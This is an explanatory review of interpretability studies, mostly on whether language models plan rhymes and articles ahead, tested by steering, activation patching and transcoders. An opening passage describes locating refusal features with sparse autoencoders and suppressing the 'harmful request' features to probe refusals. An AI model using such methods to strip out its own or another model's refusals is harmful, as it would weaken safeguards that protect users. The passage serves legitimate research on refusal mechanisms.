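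Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual refusal features. They scored each feature by the share of refused harmful prompts on which it was active, minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it was active. A feature active on 30 of 32 refused prompts and 2 of 32 answered ones would score 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. One active on only four refused prompts and no answered ones would score 0.125, even if those four refusals depended on it. The ranking produced a core of features shared between categories and a long tail of specialised ones.

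Like the 200 graphs, this score leaves out harmful prompts that the model answered. The researchers excluded these deliberately, to keep unusual behaviour out of the comparison. Their steering test uses 200 prompts, including 50 harmful prompts that the model answered and 50 harmless ones that it wrongly refused. The test can therefore show whether an intervention corrects a failure, but the features come only from cases where the model behaved as intended.

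Refusals that look identical can also differ internally. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) points out that four existing tests of models on dangerous biology measure only what a model writes or completes, so they can't distinguish a shallow refusal from a deep one. It estimates a refusal's depth using features in five categories instead of the single direction.

Joad and colleagues found that refusals of unanswerable requests partly persisted without the safety direction, which supports treating a lack of knowledge and a harmful request as separate cases. But they tested open models, and none of their 11 categories consists of questions about unknown people. The equivalent test on Claude 3.5 Haiku would be to suppress the "harmful request" features and ask about Michael Batkin. If the model still declined, its "can't answer" circuit would not depend on those features.

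## Planning in rhymed verse, tested on more poems and other models

The case study on rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues has drawn more replication attempts than any of their others. In its main example, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### One couplet and twenty-five poems

Lindsey and colleagues tested the features for "rabbit" and "habit" by intervening on the line break, where they are active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word, since "like a starving" would not fit "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, the model ended the line with "green", although that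 doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They tried the same intervention at other positions in the prompt, but it changed the final word only at the line break.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism exists. If the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end, features on the line break would not have controlled the last word, and the earlier words would not have depended on it. But the comparison of positions covers only one poem.

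Lindsey and colleagues also found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. When they injected planned words into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If that was 17 or 18 poems, the exact 95% interval lies between 0.47 and 0.88. The 70% figure is the better of the two because the sample was random, but it measures how often the model follows a plan that the researchers supplied. Like the state swaps, it doesn't show how often the model makes such a plan itself.

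If the 25 poems resembled the others, about half of them had visible planned-word features. Since injection worked in 70% of the 25, it must then have worked in at least two fifths of those without such features. Either the transcoder missed a plan in those poems, or the model will write towards a word injected at the line break even when it had not planned one.

### Forward and backward planning

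To count planned rhymes, researchers have to decide what planning is. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who also worked on the original method, proposed a definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026). They object to the practice of training a probe to read a future word from a model's activity and calling a successful reading a plan. A model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test, because its output is easy to predict, but it would not be planning. Their own definition has two causal conditions:

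- Forward planning: a representation inside the model causes it to write a particular word or concept more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

Given the prompt "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin on the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would show forward planning. But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital, so the model has not worked backwards from its goal.

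In the rabbit couplet, the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" shows forward planning, and the loss of "like a starving" shows backward planning. The comparison of positions and the test on 25 poems measured only how the line ended, so they are evidence of forward planning alone.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both conditions in five open Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B) parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their main task uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an accountant" has to choose the article before it names the profession, even though the right article depends on the profession.

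The set contains 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 need "an". A model that never planned could score 77% by always writing "a", as the two smallest models did. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models chose correctly on more than 80% of the prompts that need "a". On the prompts that need "an", only the 14B model exceeded 80%, and the 4B and 8B models scored between it and the two smallest.

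In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accountants are active on the word "is". They feed features that promote the word "accountant", and these activate features that promote "an". The researchers wrote a rule to find such planning features on every prompt without reading each graph. A feature qualified if it was active on the prompt's last word and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts on which it was most active.

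They then set a model's planning features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. On prompts that need "an", zeroing the features made the right article less likely and multiplying them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. On prompts that need "a", neither change did much. The plan seems to matter mainly when the right article is the less common one.

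As a control, the researchers repeated both interventions on an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting random features to zero occasionally made the right article less likely, but multiplying them did not consistently make it more likely. So the improvement came from the planning features rather than from disturbing the model in general.

This control doesn't exclude the simpler explanation that the accountant features push directly towards "an", without an intermediate step that works backwards from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding every other feature at its original value, which left only the direct push. The effects were much weaker, and multiplying the features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the planning features' influence therefore runs through intermediate features, such as those that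 promote "an".

The result holds for some forms of agreement and not others. In prompts about animals, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the models had to choose "is" or "are" before writing the number. Small models usually wrote "are" even when one animal remained, but then gave the right number, producing "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but didn't use its result in time to choose the verb. The larger models chose the right verb, and their planning features had a causal role there too.

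Spanish nouns, which need "el" or "la", gave a much weaker result. No model chose "la" in more than about 60% of the cases that needed it, and interventions had little effect because few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common in training, rather than acquiring a single planning mechanism.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

For the rhyme experiments, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write the lines to avoid verse the tested models might have memorised. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme, or about 80% if pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", count as rhymes.

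The researchers then traced up to 100 couplets per model, using only couplets the model had rhymed, so the graphs cannot explain why the models sometimes fail to rhyme. Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Features for the sound of "stayed" are active at the end of the first line. About halfway through the second line, features for the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention heads back to the end of the first line, and the heads bring the rhyme sound forward. When the researchers strengthened the end-of-line features early in the second line, the models larger than 0.6B rhymed more than two tokens too soon. When they suppressed those features, the same models rhymed on fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed.

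To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened the rhyme features from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of that line also changed, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

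Steering a model toward a new rhyme can change the words in the middle of the line, but this is evidence of backward planning only if the changed words suit the new rhyme better than the original words did. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, and had the steered model supply it. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. They conclude that even the larger models rarely plan far ahead in couplets.

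That test may miss weak backward planning. During steering, the rhyme features push the model towards the new sound whatever precedes the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the rest of the line. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features that seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as a "night" feature active before the model had finished "in the night". They steered the models with such features on openings from children's stories. Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the chosen word, made sense and led up to the word with a suitable phrase.

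### Steering without a transcoder

In January 2026, Maar, Paperno and colleagues reported in *What's the Plan?* that planning is universal in language models, including those with only 1B parameters. They tested 23 open models of up to 32B parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, without using transcoders. Their data consist of 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light".

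To move a model from one family to another, they took the average difference in its activity on the two families' lines, at one token and one layer. For a change from "-ing" to "-ight" the steering vector is

v = 1.5 × (average activity on "-ight" lines − average activity on "-ing" lines)

They added v at the same token and layer while the model continued a new first line ending in "-ing". After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In almost every model, steering on the last word of the first line produced the chosen rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

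This success is consistent with both planning and improvisation. Steering on the last word of the first line makes the model continue as if that line had ended with another sound. A model that used that word only when it reached the end of its own line would respond the same way.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence on the words in between. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line, nothing requires a rhyme, so a word from the right rhyme family should appear only by chance unless the rest of the second line leads up to it. Such words appeared more often than expected by chance in all the models. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme family they were steered toward about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

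Part of that effect could come from subject matter. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line about darkness leads naturally to "light" even without a planned rhyme. The steered lines are harder to explain this way because the first line stays the same, although the steering vector could carry some of the subject matter typical of "-ight" lines.

The two teams' tests of backward planning also differ in what they can detect. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so the remaining words had to lead to the rhyme by themselves, while Hanna and Ameisen kept both. The first design is better at finding slight preparation for the rhyme, and the second shows whether that preparation makes much difference when the model is rhyming.

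Maar and colleagues found the same pattern with articles. On questions about pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", steering towards the other noun shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Some are as small as the Qwen-3 models that always wrote "a" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. The results are compatible, since writing "an" somewhat more often is easier than choosing it correctly. But Maar and colleagues did not block steering's direct push towards an article, so their test is weaker evidence that the models work backwards from the noun.

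Steering on the line break, where Lindsey and colleagues found the plan, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. But when Maar and colleagues stopped Gemma 3 27B from attending to either the line break or the last word of the first line, it could still rhyme by attending to the other. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both.

These models may also plan less specifically than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar and colleagues steered from one rhyming word to another at the line break, from "light" to "night" or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than they could get by steering between rhyme families. That suggests the plans in these models determine the rhyme sound more firmly than the word, whereas the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rabbit couplet represent particular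 words.

### Information at the line break that most models don't use

A model could store its rhyme on the line break without using what it stored. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) investigated both storage and use in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70B parameters.

They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, and tested them on 200 more. One probe read the model's activity on the line break and another read it on the first word of the second line. If the line break holds special information about the rhyme, its probe should do better. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also had a clear gap, but in those families' models of 8B or smaller, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

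On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet result would not appear in just any long passage. But a line-break token that attends to the previous word would contain information about the rhyme even if the rest of the model did not use it.

To find out whether it matters, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They ran a model on a couplet whose first line ended in one word, such as "fear", and recorded its activity at one token. They then ran it on the same line ending in "fright", replaced its activity at that token with the recorded activity, and counted how many completions rhymed with "fear". Each figure below comes from 100 completions, 20 for each of five word pairs, with activity replaced at all layers.

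| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In the other eight models, patching the line break gave the new rhyme in 0% to 7% of completions. Only Gemma-3 27B makes substantial use of the line break, although the probes could read rhyme information there in many models. The 12B model is the clearest example of why probe results alone are not reliable evidence. Its line break carries a positive signal, but replacing everything stored there never changed the rhyme.

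Patching one layer at a time shows how the information moves in Gemma-3 27B. Replacing the activity on the last word works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30. Replacing the activity on the line break starts to work at about the same depth, reaching 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which move the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what those heads passed along that route gave the new rhyme in 57% of completions, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

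The sample is small, at five word pairs, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. But a separate experiment in the same paper, with steering vectors from ten rhyme families, found the change at the same depth. Maar and colleagues also singled out Gemma-3 27B, using their own prompts and steering vectors. The results on this model are therefore the best independent evidence that a line break can carry a rhyme plan.

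### The claim in three parts

In September 2026, Jacopin published a test of the result about steering positions. Jacopin splits it into three claims:

- Position: the intervention works at only one token.
- Site: that token is the line break before the line.
- Plan: features for the planned word are active on the line break before the model writes the line.

The claim about position can be true even of a model that improvises, because an intervention just before the last word might push that word into the output. The other two claims distinguish planning from improvising.

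Jacopin tested them on four small open models: Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, which is the largest at 2.6B parameters. The main experiments cover seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using five different model-transcoder pairs.

The claim about position held. In each of the seven main combinations, the intervention worked at a single token, which was the last token of the prompt in six and the one before it in the seventh. In the wider reanalysis, the last token was the effective position in all 247 pairs that showed an effect. The intervention raised the injected word's probability enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations.

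However, the last token of these prompts comes right before the rhyme, so activity there directly affects the choice of the next word. That explains why Jacopin's random features also tended to peak there. The position of the peak therefore shows only where an intervention has the most effect.

The claim about where planning happens did not hold. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the last token gave the word a probability of 0.457. The same intervention at any of the three line breaks left the probability at about 0.00000005, the same as without steering. No steering strength that Jacopin tried had an effect at a line break in any of the seven combinations.

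To test the claim about the plan, Jacopin examined every active feature on the line breaks, in the middle of lines and on the last token, and counted a feature as plan-like if it promoted the upcoming rhyme. These features were not meaningfully more common on line breaks than elsewhere. In Gemma 2 2B, they made up 0% of active features on line breaks and 0.28% in the middle of lines. This count covers only one prompt per combination.

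It also corrected an error in Jacopin's earlier code, which had read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the network and had shown three rhyme features active on the last token. When the input was read from the right point, their activity was exactly zero. The steering experiments had not revealed the mistake because they depend on what a feature writes, not on when it is active.

### Letting the model write the whole line

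The prompts in the main experiments stop just before the rhyme, so the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the line break before the last line, steered the model at that point, and let it write the whole line. This produced 8,640 lines across four pairings of a model with a transcoder.

When Jacopin injected "around" in Gemma 2 2B, it changed the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. The line began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, compared with none without steering. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which keeps the prompt's rhyme on "about". In this setting the line break is the last token of the prompt, so the feature pushed its word into the next position and had no lasting influence on the rhyme.

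The sample was large enough to rule out an effect like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment could have detected a change in the rhyme of as few as about 1% to 6% of lines, depending on the model and transcoder, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

All these experiments rely on transcoder features, so they might have failed only because Jacopin steered the wrong ones. The last experiment removes that possibility by replacing the model's activity directly, much as Ma and Rui did. It uses pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. Jacopin copied the model's activity at the line break, at every layer, from one poem to the other and let the model write the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copying, which is not a statistically significant difference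 (p = 0.12).

The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model made no detectable use of that information for the rhyme. Several controls support this reading. For example, copying the line-break activity from a poem back into the same poem changed nothing, which shows that the procedure itself does not disturb the model.

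One limit is that Gemma 2 2B found the right rhyme in only about 30% of these lines, so even a perfect transfer could hardly have moved more than about 380 of the 1,260. The eleven that did move are still far fewer. The test also covers only this model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed on at most 8% of such prompts.

Jacopin interprets the results as limiting the scope of the original claim, not refuting it. In models this small, and with these transcoders, interventions can change the rhyme only next to the rhyme itself. Jacopin regards improvisation as the simplest explanation but does not claim it as a finding, because the only evidence for it is that a few tests found no plan. The results come from few prompts and don't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

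### Why the results differ

Model size explains much of the difference between models, but not all of it. Within the Gemma family, the line break affects the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, but not in the 2B model that Jacopin tested or in the Gemma-3 models up to 12B. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grew with size in Qwen-3. But Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B are larger than Gemma-3 27B and don't use the line break. Tokenization is not a sufficient explanation either. Gemma-3 splits the comma and the line break into two tokens where Qwen3 and Llama-3 use one, but this is also true of the smaller Gemma-3 models, which show no effect. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes the 27B model.

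In Jacopin's experiments, the largest increase in the injected word's probability varied by more than six orders of magnitude between transcoders. One production set for Qwen3 never raised a word's probability above 0.000005, so a researcher with only that set would have seen almost no effect. However, transcoder quality can't explain the main disagreement, because Ma and Rui's patching and Jacopin's final experiment don't use transcoders, and in the small models both lead to the same conclusion as Jacopin's features.

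Transcoder quality matters more for the question that Lindsey and colleagues left open, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan in half of the poems or does plan in them but the transcoder fails to capture it. Patching the line break on a random sample of poems would distinguish these explanations. If patching changed the rhyme as often in poems without visible planned-word features as in the others, the transcoder would be failing to capture plans that the model makes.

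Lindsey and colleagues traced one completion backwards through an attribution graph to find whatever features the model used on that prompt. Jacopin had no such tool for these transcoders and instead searched for features whose output pointed towards rhyming words. This search favours features that make the model output a word immediately, and it would miss a plan represented in some other way. The features Jacopin meant to suppress were also inactive at the token where the intervention worked. Setting them to a negative value there only pushed the model away from the old rhyme, so Jacopin never tested suppressing an active planned-word feature.

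Small choices in the feature search can affect the results as much as the choice of model. In Llama 3.2 1B, a cross-layer transcoder first seemed to have an effect of less than 0.000001 on the last token. After Jacopin corrected how the program ranked features, the effect was about 0.9. Neither problem affects the patching results, because patching doesn't use features.

**What counts as planning.** The studies look for different things, and this accounts for much of the apparent conflict:

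| Study | What has to be true | Models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Planned-word features on the line break control the rhyme and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on some poems |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the rest of the second line leads up to it | all 23 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes the rhyme and makes the earlier words suit it | none of 5 clearly, on couplets |
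| Ma and Rui | Activity on the line break determines the rhyme | 1 of 14 |
| Jacopin | Steering works only on the line break, where planned-word features are active | none of 4 |

Whether Qwen-3 plans its rhymes depends on the definition of planning. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs and Ma and Rui's patching both show that the rhyme sound stays at the end of the first line and that the model retrieves it from there as it writes, and neither team disputes the other's measurements. Hanna and Ameisen call this mechanism forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line causes the rhyme many tokens later. Ma and Rui conclude that the model keeps referring back to the rhyme word and has formed no plan at the line break.

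Rhyme planning is nearly universal among the open models by the weakest definition, but the only published example by the strictest is Claude 3.5 Haiku. The original papers describe that model as planning particular words and arranging a line to reach them. Gemma-3 27B comes closest among the open models. Maar and colleagues could steer it from the line break and found that the words before the rhyme led up to the new one, but a single word was harder to control than a rhyme sound. Researchers outside Anthropic can't check the stricter claim in Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights and transcoder are not public.
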